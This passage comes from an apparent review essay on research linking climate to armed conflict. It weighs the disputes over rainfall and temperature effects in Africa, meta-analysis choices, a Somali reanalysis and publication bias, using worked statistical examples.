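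Climate might raise the risk of conflict more in the future than it has in the past. On average, the experts estimated that climate had substantially raised the risk in 5% of conflicts so far. They put the probability of a substantial increase at 13% with about 2°C of global warming and 26% with about 4°C, assuming that societies stayed as they are now. Their individual estimates for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%, which shows how little past experience helps in making such a forecast.

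An exercise like this produces no new data, and the range is wide partly because the organizers invited people who disagreed. That makes the points of agreement more informative, since neither side chose the panel to suit itself. The experts also acknowledged that the relationships found in this literature may not hold in other periods, because most of the statistical work covers the years since 1945. Armed conflict in those years came largely from the collapse of colonial empires and the weakness of the states that replaced them.

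### Adaptation, and violence in times of plenty

Critics of the scarcity theory object that it treats people as helpless, when people can trade, negotiate and adapt. Mach and colleagues add that scarcity can prompt people to set up fair ways of sharing a resource, and can reduce fighting because people spend more time finding food.

Adaptation explains why drought's effect on violence may be small and vary so much. It doesn't disprove an estimate that drought raises violence, because such an estimate already includes whatever adapting people managed to do. It does count against any claim that scarcity inevitably leads to war. On the African baseline given earlier, a new civil war begins in 1.2% of country-years. If a severe drought raised that by half, to 1.8%, more than 98% of such droughts would still pass without a new civil war.

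Violence in times of plenty is a harder problem for the theory. In East Africa, Raleigh and Kniveton found that cattle raids and attacks on civilians were more likely in wetter periods. Koubi gives several possible reasons. Good rain produces healthier animals and richer pasture, so there is more worth taking. It also washes away the raiders' tracks and thickens the vegetation where they hide. Armed groups seek out food too. In north-eastern Nigeria, the Islamist group Boko Haram has attacked farmers to seize what it can eat or sell. Xie and colleagues add that government forces sometimes target rich farming areas for similar reasons.

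These cases show that violence can occur without scarcity, but scarcity may still contribute to it. In Jiang and LaFree's research on piracy, which Koubi also describes, warmer seas off East Africa reduce the fish catch, and piracy increases as fishermen look for other income. In the South China Sea, warmer water increases the catch, and piracy falls. Heat alone cannot explain these opposite results, but changes in income can. Raiders may therefore attack when what they can steal is worth more, while fishermen may turn to piracy when they lose their income.

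The effect of a disaster also depends on whom it hurts. Xie and colleagues report that when a disaster damages the warring parties themselves, fighting usually eases in the short term. If it weakens the state or benefits a rebel group, the rebels tend to step up their attacks. In the Philippines, Eastin and Zech found that poverty after disasters made it easier for pro-government militias to recruit. The size of a shock is therefore not enough to predict whether violence will rise, because the same loss can weaken one side or both.

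### Selby's case against the statistical programme

The critics discussed so far accept that statistics could settle the matter if researchers used them well. Selby's 2014 article *Positivist climate conflict research* rejects the statistical approach itself. He argues that the correlations are specious because they always depend on arbitrary or untenable decisions about how to code events and what causes what. He says even sound correlations would not be a reliable basis for predicting the effects of climate change. He also accuses the research of reproducing stereotypes and policy agendas from the global North.

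If the coding of conflicts is too arbitrary to support a positive result, it is also too arbitrary to support a finding of no effect, or of an effect limited to farming groups. Most critics don't want that consequence, and although Selby can consistently accept it, Buhaug and colleagues can't. Arbitrary coding is a reason to try several definitions and see whether the answer changes, as Michelini did, before giving up on counting conflicts.

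His warning about prediction has much wider support. The experts on Mach's panel also thought extrapolating from past relationships was highly uncertain, because the outcome depends on future wealth, state strength and international order. The charge about Northern stereotypes concerns where the research comes from, so it is not evidence that any particular estimate is false. But it could help explain which places researchers choose to study and which explanations they consider first.

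The Syrian civil war shows both the value and the limits of this kind of criticism. Kelley and colleagues argued in 2015 that a severe drought had contributed to the war's outbreak by driving farmers into the cities. Xie and colleagues credit Selby and others with debunking the strongest versions of that argument, but also cite more recent evidence that unusually low rainfall was one cause among several, and probably not the most important. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on climate security, Selby, Daoust and Hoffmann (2022) still describe the evidence behind the conventional view as weak or, at best, contested.

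### What remains in dispute

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel never claimed that climate was the main cause of conflict, and they admitted in 2013 that they could not identify the mechanisms. Burke went further when he co-wrote the Mach study, which describes climate's role as small compared with other causes. The trio's estimates later fell, which brought them closer to their critics.

Their 2024 update still reports a highly significant average effect, and they have long argued that many studies with null results were too imprecise to rule out a large one. *Identifying the impact of rainfall variability on conflicts at the monthly level* offers another reply to the null results on rainfall. The studies that found no significant link all used annual figures. If the rains fail during the growing season and floods come after the harvest, the yearly total may look normal even though farmers have lost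 their crop. This could explain some of the null results, though a researcher who tries many ways of measuring rain is also more likely to find a link by chance.

They also don't accept that an average is useless when places differ. An average is a poor guide to any one country, but someone estimating how many extra conflicts a hot decade would bring worldwide needs it.

The central estimates are no longer far apart. When Buhaug and colleagues reran the meta-analysis for civil conflict alone, they got a median effect of 3.5% per 1σ, slightly more than the 2.5% or so implied by the other side's 2024 projections. The two figures cover different kinds of conflict and come from different methods, so it means little that one is larger. But Buhaug and colleagues regard their 3.5% as inconclusive, because the effects behind it range from strongly negative to strongly positive.

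## Do the results depend on how the analysis is set up?

The 3.5% that Buhaug and colleagues found in 2014 and the 11.1% in the original 2013 meta-analysis come largely from the same studies. They differ because the two teams matched fighting with weather from different years and counted different measures of weather. Analysts must also decide how to define a bad year, what to hold constant and what kind of statistical model to use. Four disputes show how much these choices matter.

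### Rainfall and African civil conflict

*Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004) brought the standard design into this field. In it, Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti used rainfall to test whether a shrinking economy makes civil conflict more likely in sub-Saharan Africa. Because war also shrinks economies, they used only the part of economic growth that rainfall could explain, a technique called instrumental variables. Rainfall suited this purpose because the median country irrigated only 1% of its cropland. Their data covered 41 countries from 1981 to 1999, with a civil conflict under way in 27% of country-years. They concluded that a fall of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points, an increase of nearly half.

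They measured rain by its percentage change from one year to the next. In a 2011 comment, also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, the economist Antonio Ciccone objected that this measure does not distinguish a drought from the end of a wet spell. Rainfall soon returns to normal, so it usually drops after a very wet year even though nobody is short of water. In this invented example, normal rainfall is 1,000 mm in both countries.

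| Year | Country A: rainfall (mm) | Country A: change | Country B: rainfall (mm) | Country B: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 | – |
| 2 | 1,250 | +25% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 3 | 1,000 | −20% | 800 | −20% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 | +25% |

In year 3 rainfall drops 20% in both countries, but only B has a drought. If a conflict then breaks out in A in year 4, an analyst who looks at yearly changes will connect it with the previous year's drop in rainfall, while one who looks at levels will see that the only unusual year was the wet one, two years before the conflict.

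Ciccone also showed how far this could mislead. Suppose the chance of conflict depends on the logarithm of rainfall this year, last year and the year before, with coefficients α₀, α₁ and α₂, and that each year's rainfall is independent of the others. A regression on this year's and last year's changes will then give last year's change the coefficient

b = (α₀ + α₁ − 2α₂) ÷ 3

If the three coefficients are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.08, more rain always raises the risk of conflict. But b is −0.04, so the regression seems to show that less rain raises it.

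Something like this happened in the original data. When Ciccone related outbreaks of conflict to yearly changes in rainfall, the previous year's change had a coefficient of −0.120, in line with the 2004 result. When he used rainfall levels instead, the previous year's level had little effect (−0.026, standard error 0.069), while the level two years earlier had a positive coefficient (0.156, standard error 0.068). So outbreaks tended to come two years after wet years. With data extended to 2009, he found no robust link between rainfall and conflict in either form.

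Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that the original question was about income, whereas Ciccone had tested only rain. They repeated the analysis with rainfall levels in place of changes. The estimated effect of the previous year's growth shrank by a quarter, and the p-value for the effect of growth on conflict rose from 0.025 to 0.053. They also defended the use of changes. If conflict depends on changes in rainfall, the coefficients on rainfall last year and the year before should be equal in size and opposite in sign, and they were −0.115 and +0.110. Miguel and Satyanath thought it plausible that changes matter because behavioural economists have found that people react strongly to losing what they recently had.

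The match is less impressive than it looks, because each coefficient has a standard error of nearly 0.08 and many other patterns would have passed the same test. Ciccone writes that the data reject a negative effect of last year's rain, but his evidence is also imprecise. His 95% interval for outbreaks runs from about −0.16 to +0.11, which includes the −0.12 that the 2004 result implies.

The results also changed with small changes in the data. In a longer reply the year before, *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict*, Miguel and Satyanath had blamed Ciccone's findings partly on incorrect code and outdated conflict data. Ciccone answered that they failed to reproduce one of his results because they had lost 41 of the 743 observations, one for each country. Miguel and Satyanath also report that the newly released conflict data had a correlation of only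 0.85 with the old data, and the new rainfall data only 0.89. They thought such revisions mattered more than the choice between changes and levels of rainfall.

Their best point is that rainfall stopped predicting economic growth after 1999. The F-statistic, which measures the strength of that relationship, fell from 4.5 to 0.8. If rain no longer affects income much, then finding no link between rain and conflict is little evidence about whether income affects conflict. But economists usually want an F-statistic of at least 10 before they trust this technique, so the evidence was weak even in the earlier period. In a follow-up, *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict*, Ciccone examined income directly. He showed that a method not designed for short-lived shocks can make a loss of income seem to raise the risk of conflict when it actually lowers it.

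Ciccone was right about the measure, and the 2004 study is not good evidence that drought leads to civil conflict. But Miguel and Satyanath were right that this does not refute an effect of income, and their version with levels gives weak support for one. They also wrote that they had yet to see a local study linking better rain with more conflict. That point is weaker, because Raleigh and Kniveton have since found more violence in wet periods in East Africa.

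### Temperature and African civil war

In 2009 Burke, Miguel, Satyanath and two colleagues turned from rainfall to temperature, reporting in *Warming Increases Risk of Civil War in Africa* that civil war in sub-Saharan Africa was significantly more likely in warmer years. Combining this result with climate projections, they estimated that armed conflict would increase by roughly 60% by 2030, with 390,000 more battle deaths if future wars were as deadly as recent ones. A later review, *The Impact of Climate-Change-Related Disasters on Africa's Economic Growth, Agriculture, and Conflicts*, gives the projected increase as 54%.

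Buhaug (2010), in *Climate Not to Blame for African Civil Wars*, tried many other specifications, with different measures of drought, heat and civil war, and concluded that climate variability is a poor predictor of armed conflict. *The Effects of Temperature on Political Violence* lists his main objections to the 2009 study: it left out relevant violence in the Sahel, counted only wars with very high death tolls, used country fixed effects, and covered two decades in which warming and conflict happened to coincide. After 2002, Africa kept warming but had less conflict.

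The decline in wars after 2002 is a serious problem for the projection, but it does not show that hot years had no effect. Economic growth could have reduced the number of wars while a hot year still made war more likely than it would otherwise have been.

Burke's team objected most strongly to Buhaug's controls. In a passage reprinted in NYU DRI's *The Climate and Civil War Relationship*, they complain that many of his specifications had no country fixed effects. Without them, a model partly compares hot countries with cool ones, which the standard design is meant to avoid. They also complain that some specifications included variables that biased all the other coefficients. Economists call a variable a "bad control" if the cause under study affects it.

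The earlier example of income shows how large the error can be. Suppose conflict occurs in 20% of years when incomes are low and 10% of years when they are high, whatever the temperature. Because heat ruins crops, incomes are low in eight out of ten hot years, but in only two out of ten normal years. The risk of conflict is then 18% in a hot year and 12% in a normal one, so heat raises it by half. An analysis that holds income fixed would find no effect of heat, because it compares hot and normal years with the same income, and the risk in those years is the same.

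A bad control can also create an effect that does not exist. High incomes are unusual in a very hot year and may reflect something else, such as a competent government that invested in irrigation. If an analyst compares hot and normal years with the same high income, the hot ones will tend to come from better-run countries, so heat may appear to reduce conflict. If the analyst can deal with this problem, holding income fixed can still help show whether heat affects conflict in ways other than through income, but it does not measure the total effect of heat.

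Buhaug's conclusion was about prediction, and a poor predictor can still be a cause. In the example, a hot year raises the risk of conflict by half, but someone who knows only that the year is hot should still predict peace, which has an 82% chance.

Hsiang and Meng (2014), in *Reconciling disagreement over climate–conflict results in Africa*, made the different criticism that Buhaug's conclusion relied on missing or incorrect tests, including in his comparison with the 2009 results. Such mistakes are easy to make. Suppose one model estimates an effect of 10%, with an interval from 2% to 18%, and another estimates 5%, with an interval from −3% to 13%. Only the first estimate is significantly different from zero, but that does not mean the two differ significantly from each other. Hsiang and Meng ran the tests they considered correct and found no grounds in Buhaug's paper for rejecting the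 original result.

Buhaug had the better case on the choice of period. *Climate and Civil War* (Burke, Dykema and colleagues, 2010) showed that the result for 1981 to 2002 held with other climate data and other codings of major war, and was even stronger with the climate data that Buhaug preferred. But it also found that the relationship weakened over the following decade, when African economies grew at an unprecedented rate and there were very few large wars. So there is good evidence that heat and major civil war were correlated in Africa for about twenty years, but nobody could safely project that relationship to 2030. The alternative codings also covered only major wars, so they don't establish anything about smaller conflicts.

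### The 2014 exchange over the average

Buhaug's group made three changes to the 2013 meta-analysis. They kept only studies of civil conflict, added climate measures that the original had left out, and used the previous period's climate, which for most studies meant the previous year's. Their supplement shows the effect of each change.

| Version | Median effect per 1σ | Range containing 95% of effects |
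|---|---|---|
| 2013 analysis | 11.0% | −2.7% to 27.3% |
| Civil conflict only | 9.7% | −5.9% to 30.5% |
| Added climate measures | 7.6% | −5.2% to 20.8% |
| Previous period's climate | −0.1% | −12.3% to 22.9% |
| All three changes | 3.5% | −13.1% to 23.4% |
| First two changes, with same-period climate | 7.4% | −6.1% to 24.0% |

The lag matters most because it removes the average effect on its own. It is meant to ensure that the weather being measured came before the fighting. Most of the studies use yearly data, so if fighting breaks out in February, most of that year's weather comes after it. Armed groups also need time to recruit and organise. But a full-year lag misses any effect within the same year, such as fighting in October after a harvest fails in June. If hot weather only brings fighting forward, the following year will be unusually peaceful, and an analyst who looks only at that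 year will conclude that heat prevents conflict.

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014), in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*, replied that most of the literature was about climate in the same year, so the critics had tested an effect that few researchers had claimed. They gave their own estimates:

| Analysis of civil conflict | Effect per 1σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Same period | 10.0% | 1.8 |
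| Previous period, critics' climate measures | 3.9% | 1.7 |
| Both periods added together, critics' climate measures | 4.1% | 1.7 |

The last row is the most useful because only the sum of both periods gives the net effect. That sum is less than half the same-year figure, but timing may not explain the whole difference, because the first row uses the 2013 choice of climate measures and the last uses the critics' longer list. For temperature alone, the effect over both periods was larger, at 11.2% (standard error 3.7).

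The choice of climate measures is a problem because many studies test several, such as rainfall, temperature and a drought index, but the 2013 meta-analysis used just one from each study. Buhaug and colleagues added 12 estimates that it had left out. All were below the meta-analysis's average, and none was statistically significant. Couttenier and Soubeyran, for example, had found an effect for a drought index but not for rainfall or temperature.

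Hsiang and colleagues answered that the purpose of a meta-analysis is to summarise each study's main result. But researchers often decide which result is the main one after seeing the estimates, so an average of main results tends to be too high. Including every measure can make the average too low, because a poor measure of drought will show a weak effect even if the true effect is strong. The best estimate probably lies between the two.

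Overlap between the studies affects the margin of error. Of the 22 modern studies in the 2013 analysis, 19 included African countries, and about half of those covered only sub-Saharan Africa since 1980. Buhaug and colleagues compared what two of the studies had left unexplained and found a correlation of 0.61. If n studies each have a standard error s, and every pair has a correlation r, the standard error of their average is

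s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

If 21 studies each have a standard error of 6 points and are independent, their average has a standard error of 1.3 points, the same as the published figure. If every pair has a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the average rises to 5.1 points, and the interval around an average of 11.1% widens from about 9% to 14% to about 1% to 21%. Hsiang and colleagues point out that they tried a correlation of 0.7 in 2013 and the average was still significant. So overlap does not overturn the 2013 result, but it makes the average much less precise than it appeared from the headline figures.

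Overlap is more damaging to the reply's smaller estimates, 3.9% and 4.1%, which come from 16 estimates taken from only ten studies. If their standard errors assume independence, as the original ones did, an average correlation of just 0.1 would increase those errors by more than half, and neither estimate would then be significant. Even without this correction, the evidence for both is weaker than the reply suggests. It reports p-values below 0.01, but the usual two-sided test gives about 0.02 for the 3.9% estimate and 0.01 for the 4.1% estimate. The two-period estimate for temperature exceeds the threshold for significance by a wider margin.

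The 2013 analysis used two methods, and only one allowed effects to differ between settings. The other, which weighted each estimate only by its precision, produced the headline average of 11.1% and its narrow interval. According to the supplement by Buhaug and colleagues, this second method gave a study of mostly nonviolent land invasions in Brazil ten times the weight of one on civil war in sub-Saharan Africa and a hundred times the weight of one on riots in India.

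Some rainfall studies assume that conflict becomes more likely as rain decreases, while others count unusually wet and unusually dry conditions as equally extreme. Bohlken and Sergenti linked riots in India to falling rainfall, whereas Hendrix and Salehyan found somewhat more violence in Africa when rain was abundant. The 2013 analysis presented both as evidence of the same effect. That is reasonable for testing whether extreme weather matters, but the African result is not evidence that shortage leads to violence.

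The angriest disagreement was over the intervals. Buhaug and colleagues concluded that they could not reject the hypothesis of no association because the range containing 95% of the effects included zero. Hsiang and colleagues called this a basic statistical error and gave the example of a hundred people whose ages are spread evenly from 1 to 100. Their average age is 50.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 44.7 to 56.3. The middle 95% of the ages run from about 4 to 96, but that does not mean the average could be 4.

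The reply is right on that point. The range of effects shows how much the effect varies between settings, so it cannot be used to test whether the average effect is zero.

For a new setting, though, the range is what matters. With an average of 11.1% and a between-study spread of two-thirds of that, or 7.4 points, about 95% of true effects should lie within

11.1 ± 1.96 × 7.4, or roughly −3% to 26% per 1σ

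This assumes that the effects follow a bell curve and that the average is known exactly. About one setting in fifteen would then have a negative effect. The wider range given earlier, −5% to 32%, describes study results, which also vary because of sampling error. So Buhaug's group drew the wrong conclusion about the average from an interval that is right for predicting a new case.

The coding errors changed the results much less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Hsiang and colleagues found that the critics had taken drought indices and El Niño out of the temperature group, and that a case-sensitive search had dropped a large temperature effect in East Africa. Both mistakes lowered the estimate for temperature, but correcting the analysis gave an overall effect of 3.9%, close to the critics' 3.5%. Hsiang and colleagues also complained that the critics had "inexplicably" dropped two studies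 with large effects, but the critics explained in their supplement that they lacked the data to calculate lagged effects for those studies.

Hsiang and colleagues concluded that differences of opinion about statistical methods did not explain the disagreement. Judging by their own figures, however, most of it comes from such differences, namely over which lag and climate measures to use and what an interval means. On balance, climate appears to have a small positive average effect on civil conflict, which may not be distinguishable from zero once overlap is taken into account, and the effect of temperature appears larger and better supported.

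### Large and small areas, long and short periods

Many studies in these disputes treat each country in each year as one observation, so a drought in the north and heavy rain in the south can average out to a normal year. Ciccone ended his comment by calling for more detailed data, and Miguel and Satyanath agreed with him on that.

Smaller areas create a different problem, because violence can move. Suppose drought drives herders out of one district and they fight with farmers in the next. A study that compares each district's violence with its own rainfall may find that drought made the first district more peaceful. It will also miss the drought's effect on the second, where rainfall was normal. An armed group that shifts its attacks from wet areas to dry ones can also produce a large local effect without raising the national total. An estimate for map squares therefore can't be treated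 as an estimate for a whole country, even if both use the same data on weather and fighting.

The results also depend on the length of the period. *Identifying the impact of rainfall variability on conflicts at the monthly level* found that dry months did not make conflict more likely, but that very heavy rain made it less likely. The proposed explanation is that floods block roads and damage shelters, fighters can't see far in heavy rain, and they may also be busy with their crops. Other research cited there found that a dry month increases social unrest in Africa by raising food prices and making food less secure, and a study of Twitter messages in Kenya found that people can react to water shortages within a day.

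These findings need not conflict. Heavy rain can keep fighters at home this month and produce a good harvest several months later. That harvest may give people less reason to fight, or it may give armed groups more to steal. A monthly study mostly picks up the immediate effect of the rain, while a yearly study combines all these effects. The best time period to use therefore depends on how weather affects conflict, which researchers are often still trying to find out.

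### Heat and violence in Somalia

Researchers still have to choose a model when they have more detailed data, as a recent reanalysis of a study of violence in Somalia shows. Maystadt and Ecker (2014) used 2,808 monthly observations from 18 regions between 1997 and 2009. They concluded that extreme heat increased the number of violent events, mainly through its effect on livestock prices. Palandri and colleagues reran the part of the study that relates weather directly to violence.

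The original linear model gave 0.71 more violent events a month for each unit of unusual heat, with a standard error of 0.25. But the software that calculated the standard error had mishandled the correlation between errors in nearby months. The corrected standard error was 0.37, which left the result just short of significance at the 5% level even with the model unchanged.

Palandri and colleagues then changed the model. A region can't have fewer than zero violent events in a month, and in roughly two-thirds of the observations it had none. A few months had a great many. Counts like these make the usual significance tests less trustworthy, as noted earlier. A negative binomial model is designed for counts that are often zero and occasionally very large. In simplified form:

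log(expected events) = β × unusual heat + region constant + month constant

With this model, β was 0.01 (standard error 0.12) or 0.08 (standard error 0.11), depending on which constants the researchers included. These estimates can't be compared directly with the 0.71, because they are on a logarithmic scale and the 0.71 is in events. A β of 0.08 means about 8% more events, or about 0.17 extra events a month in a region that averages two.

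The 95% interval around that 8% runs from about −13% to +34%, so the temperature effect is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But the data are still compatible with effects larger than the 2013 average, although a unit of heat here may not be the same as 1σ.

The second change concerned differences between regions. The usual model gives all 18 regions the same slope, which statisticians call full pooling. Estimating each slope separately would produce wild results for regions with little fighting, such as Awdal, which had just one violent event in 13 years. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each region's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the region's own data are less precise. In its simplest form:

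partially pooled estimate = w × region's own estimate + (1 − w) × average

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the region's own estimate and τ is the spread of true effects between regions. Suppose the average effect is 2%, τ is 10 points, and two regions each have an estimated effect of 20%. If the first has a standard error of 5 points, w is 0.8 and its partially pooled estimate is 16.4%. If the second has a standard error of 20 points, w is 0.2 and its partially pooled estimate is 5.6%.

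With partial pooling, the average coefficient on unusual heat was still not significant, at 0.12 (standard error 0.13). The regions differed most in their response to the length of a hot spell. Longer spells went with more violence in the southern regions of Banaadir, Bay and Gedo, while the effect elsewhere was negative or very uncertain.

Palandri and colleagues say that most of the change in the results came from the count model, and their test of predictions supports this. They scored each model on how well it predicted observations it had not been fitted to. Switching from the linear model to the count model improved the score by about 5,230 points, while partial pooling of regions added about 28.

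Defenders of the original result could still reply that the two models estimate different things. The linear model estimates the average number of extra events, so the most violent regions can dominate it. The count model estimates a percentage change. If heat causes many more attacks in Banaadir, which contains the capital, Mogadishu, but no extra attacks in most other regions, the national total still rises. Banaadir and Bay had the fewest months without violence, so a larger effect there would also fit Michelini's finding that drought matters more where the risk of conflict is already high.

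One reanalysis can show that a published result depends on its model, but not how many others do. The 2013 meta-analysis included an earlier version of the Somali study, but dropping one study out of 21 would probably not change the average much. Many of the other studies record only whether a conflict occurred, so the argument for a count model does not apply to them directly. Even so, the finding is a reason to check the rest of the literature, because the 2013 team reanalysed other researchers' data with the same kind of linear model and so would not have noticed this problem. Xie and colleagues' 2024 review still lists Maystadt and Ecker among the studies that link drought to violence.

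## Are the published studies a fair sample?

The Somali reanalysis corrected how one study handled its data. But an average of many studies can mislead even if each is sound, because the studies may be unrepresentative. Researchers decide which places to study, researchers and journals decide which results to publish, and literature reviewers decide which of those to count. Correcting for one of these kinds of selection may not correct for the others. Including unpublished papers, for instance, adds no evidence about a country that nobody has studied.

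### Which results get published

Publication bias is common in most fields, according to *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024). It distorts a meta-analysis because the missing studies differ systematically from the published ones. Journals cause only part of this bias, since many researchers never submit results that are statistically insignificant or have an unexpected sign.

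An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose the true effect is 2.5% per 1σ everywhere, about what the 2024 projections imply, and each study has a standard error of 4 points. A positive estimate is then significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 × 4, or 7.84%. Of 1,000 such studies, about 91 would find a significant positive effect, 5 a significant negative one, and 904 nothing significant. If m is the true effect and s the standard error, the average of the significant positive estimates is

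m + s × φ(c) ÷ (1 − Φ(c)), where c = 1.96 − m ÷ s

Here φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c, and 1 − Φ(c) is the area under the curve beyond c. In the example c is 1.335, the height is 0.164 and the area is 0.091, so the average is about 9.7%. That is nearly four times the true effect, although every study was done honestly and correctly. More precise studies exaggerate less:

| Standard error (points) | Share of studies with a significant positive result | Average of those results |
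|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 24% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 71% | 3.0% |

In practice, journals also publish some of the results that this filter excludes. If they published a fifth of those in the first row, the published average would be 4.4%.

The example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that the climate literature is biased, because a true effect of 10% would also produce published estimates of around 10%. It does show why the agreement between studies that Hsiang, Burke and Miguel emphasised in 2013 can't settle the question. About a quarter of all the estimates in the first row would be negative, but a filter would leave nearly all the published ones positive.

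The share of significant results is a slightly better clue. Of the 50 studies in the 2013 analysis that used formal tests, 37 (74%) found a significant effect at the 5% level. For that share of studies to reach significance, the true effect has to be about 2.6 times the standard error. If the true effect were 2.5%, standard errors would have to be below 1 point. Some of the crime studies were that precise, but none of the 21 modern estimates for intergroup conflict can have been, since even their weighted average had a standard error of 1.3 points. So either the effects in those settings were well above 2.5%, or selection increased the number of significant results.

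Hsiang, Burke and Miguel thought publication bias was unlikely to explain their findings, and gave six reasons. One was that they had included working papers, which no journal editor had yet accepted. Including these papers helps, but it can't recover results that were never written up, and researchers usually write working papers hoping to publish them.

Their best argument is that they reanalysed the raw data from many of the studies with a single model. This removes the advantage a researcher would gain by trying ten sets of control variables and reporting the most impressive result, and some results did weaken. But reanalysis keeps each study's original choice of country, period and weather measure. For example, the link between heat and civil war in Africa was strong from 1981 to 2002 and weaker afterwards, and a different model could not reveal that change from data that stop in 2002.

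They also checked whether t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) rose with sample size, and found no systematic evidence of strong bias, either in absolute terms or compared with other social sciences. When an effect is real, a study with four times as much independent data should have a t-statistic about twice as large. If researchers instead keep adjusting their analysis until it reaches significance, t-statistics will cluster just above 2 whatever the sample size.

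This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out moderate bias, and comparison with other social sciences is a weak test if most fields have the same problem. Sample size is also a poor measure of information here. Dividing a country into 1,000 map squares gives a study many more observations, but neighbouring squares have nearly the same weather.

The remaining reasons are weaker. One is that the results recur in several disciplines, but journals in all of them may prefer positive findings. Another is that many researchers had little stake in the result, because they used weather only as a tool for studying something else. That is fair where weather was one control variable among many, but not for studies like the 2004 one on rainfall and African conflict, which used rain to measure the effect of income on conflict. If rain had been unrelated to conflict, that study would have had no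 effect of income to report.

Finally, they suggested that after so many positive findings, researchers had more to gain from publishing a different result. This may well be true, and 78% of the studies had appeared since 2009. But then selection could have changed direction, with early studies exaggerating the effect and later ones understating it.

Burke and colleagues do not mention a test for publication bias in their column on the 2024 update. Tests by other researchers cover neighbouring subjects. *Natural Resources and Conflict*, a meta-analysis by Vesco and colleagues, pooled 922 estimates from 41 articles on whether the scarcity or abundance of resources, from water and farmland to diamonds and oil, affects armed conflict within countries. It included a version of the Egger test, which in its simplest form fits a line:

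t-statistic = a + b × (1 ÷ standard error)

If nothing has been filtered out, the t-statistic is the true effect divided by the standard error, plus noise, so a should be near zero and b near the true effect. An a far from zero suggests that imprecise studies needed unusually large estimates to get published. In the invented example, the line through the three published averages has an a of about 2.2, which is correct evidence of filtering. But b is only about 0.8, although the true effect is 2.5, so a test can detect publication bias and still overcorrect for it.

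Vesco and colleagues conclude that resources and conflict are genuinely related, though the relationship varies with the resource and the method. They also suggest that selection may explain why the variance of the t-statistics rises from 18 to 28 when they keep only significant estimates. The rise is not good evidence of selection, because removing the t-statistics closest to zero increases the variance even without selection.

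The test closest to the scarcity argument is about income. In *Internal conflicts and shocks*, Laville and Mandon (2025) examined 2,464 estimates from 64 recent studies of how changes in local income affect conflict in low- and middle-income countries. They found several publication biases related to the researchers' choice of methods. In a 2023 working paper with the same title, they report that studies are less likely to be published if they do not find the effects that researchers expect. In a summary for the Global Development blog, they write that journals favour results in which a fall in income raises the risk of conflict. Nearly 70% of the studies look at harmful effects of income shocks.

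After correcting for this selection, Laville and Mandon found that shocks that made farmers richer were associated with less local conflict, while shocks that made them poorer had no effect on average. If that is right, it counts against the theory that scarcity causes violence, and a linear model could easily obscure it. Suppose the risk of conflict is 8% after a good harvest and 10% after a normal or bad one. If the three kinds of harvest are equally common, a straight line fitted to these figures rises by one percentage point for each step towards a worse harvest. A reader would conclude that bad harvests raise the risk of conflict, even though the risk is the same after a bad harvest as after a normal one.

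The correction may have gone too far, as it does in the Egger example. An average of zero can also combine places where losses raise violence with places where they lower it. The estimates are local, so they would miss fighting that moved elsewhere. Even so, this is the most direct independent check on whether losing income leads to violence, and it weakens the case.

### Which results a review counts

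Reviewers also select among the studies. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* points out that studies are more likely to get into a meta-analysis if they are easily available, free or from the reviewer's own discipline. The dispute over the 2013 analysis was mostly about deliberate rules for choosing studies, which can also distort an average.

Buhaug and colleagues complained that the meta-analysis took a single estimate from each study, "usually the strongest". The 12 estimates they added, described in the previous section, reduced the median from 11.0% to 7.6%. Picking the strongest estimate can inflate the median even if every result is published. Suppose a study measures the weather in three ways, each with a true effect of 2.5% and a standard error of 4 points. If the three estimates are independent, the largest will average about 5.9%. If every pair has a correlation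 of 0.5, which is more realistic for measures of the same weather, it will average about 4.9%.

They also objected to a rule that studies had to use new data, which excluded many papers that revisited an earlier finding. As a result, the 2004 study was the only one the meta-analysis used for the relationship between rainfall and civil conflict across countries. The 2009 study of African civil wars had found no significant effect of rainfall, but the meta-analysis used only its significant result for temperature. It also left out Miguel and Satyanath's 2011 paper, in which they accepted that the rainfall effect disappears once the data extend into the 2000s.

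Hsiang and colleagues replied that they had left out exact replications to avoid counting the same evidence twice, and had used later work to interpret earlier findings. They had also fully included Buhaug's 2010 paper, which challenged their result for temperature. Its inclusion answers the charge that they ignored critics, but not the complaint about rainfall. When a longer series replaces a shorter one, a reviewer can avoid double counting by keeping the longer one.

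Giving every measure equal weight would create a different distortion. Theisen, Holtermann and Buhaug tried more than 20 measures of drought in a single study and found no significant effect for any of them. Buhaug and colleagues left these out of their reanalysis. Had they included them all with equal weight, that one study of Africa would have counted as much as the entire 2013 sample. A better rule is to use every measure but give each study a fixed total weight.

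Hsiang and colleagues tested how many missing studies it would take to overturn their result. They took the estimate furthest below their average, from the study by Theisen, Holtermann and Buhaug, and added copies of it to the original 21 studies.

| Copies added | Average effect per 1σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 10.4% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 8.2% | 1.3 |

They would have needed more than 80 copies to make the average lose significance, which would mean they had overlooked about four in five studies. They reasonably considered this implausible.

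But the test makes the result look safer than it is, because the copied estimate is very imprecise. Each copy has little weight, so it takes many to move the average. The imprecision shows in the standard error, which stays at 1.3 even after 20 copies. It would have fallen to about 0.9 if the copies had been as informative as the original studies.

The test also assumes that the studies are independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.7, a value the authors tried in 2013, the standard error would be about 5.1 and the average would have to exceed 10.0% to be significant. The average would still be significant with five copies (10.4%) but not with 20 (8.2%). A correlation of 0.7 is probably too high, but it reduces the number of missing studies needed to eliminate significance from more than 80 to somewhere between 5 and 20. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on independence.

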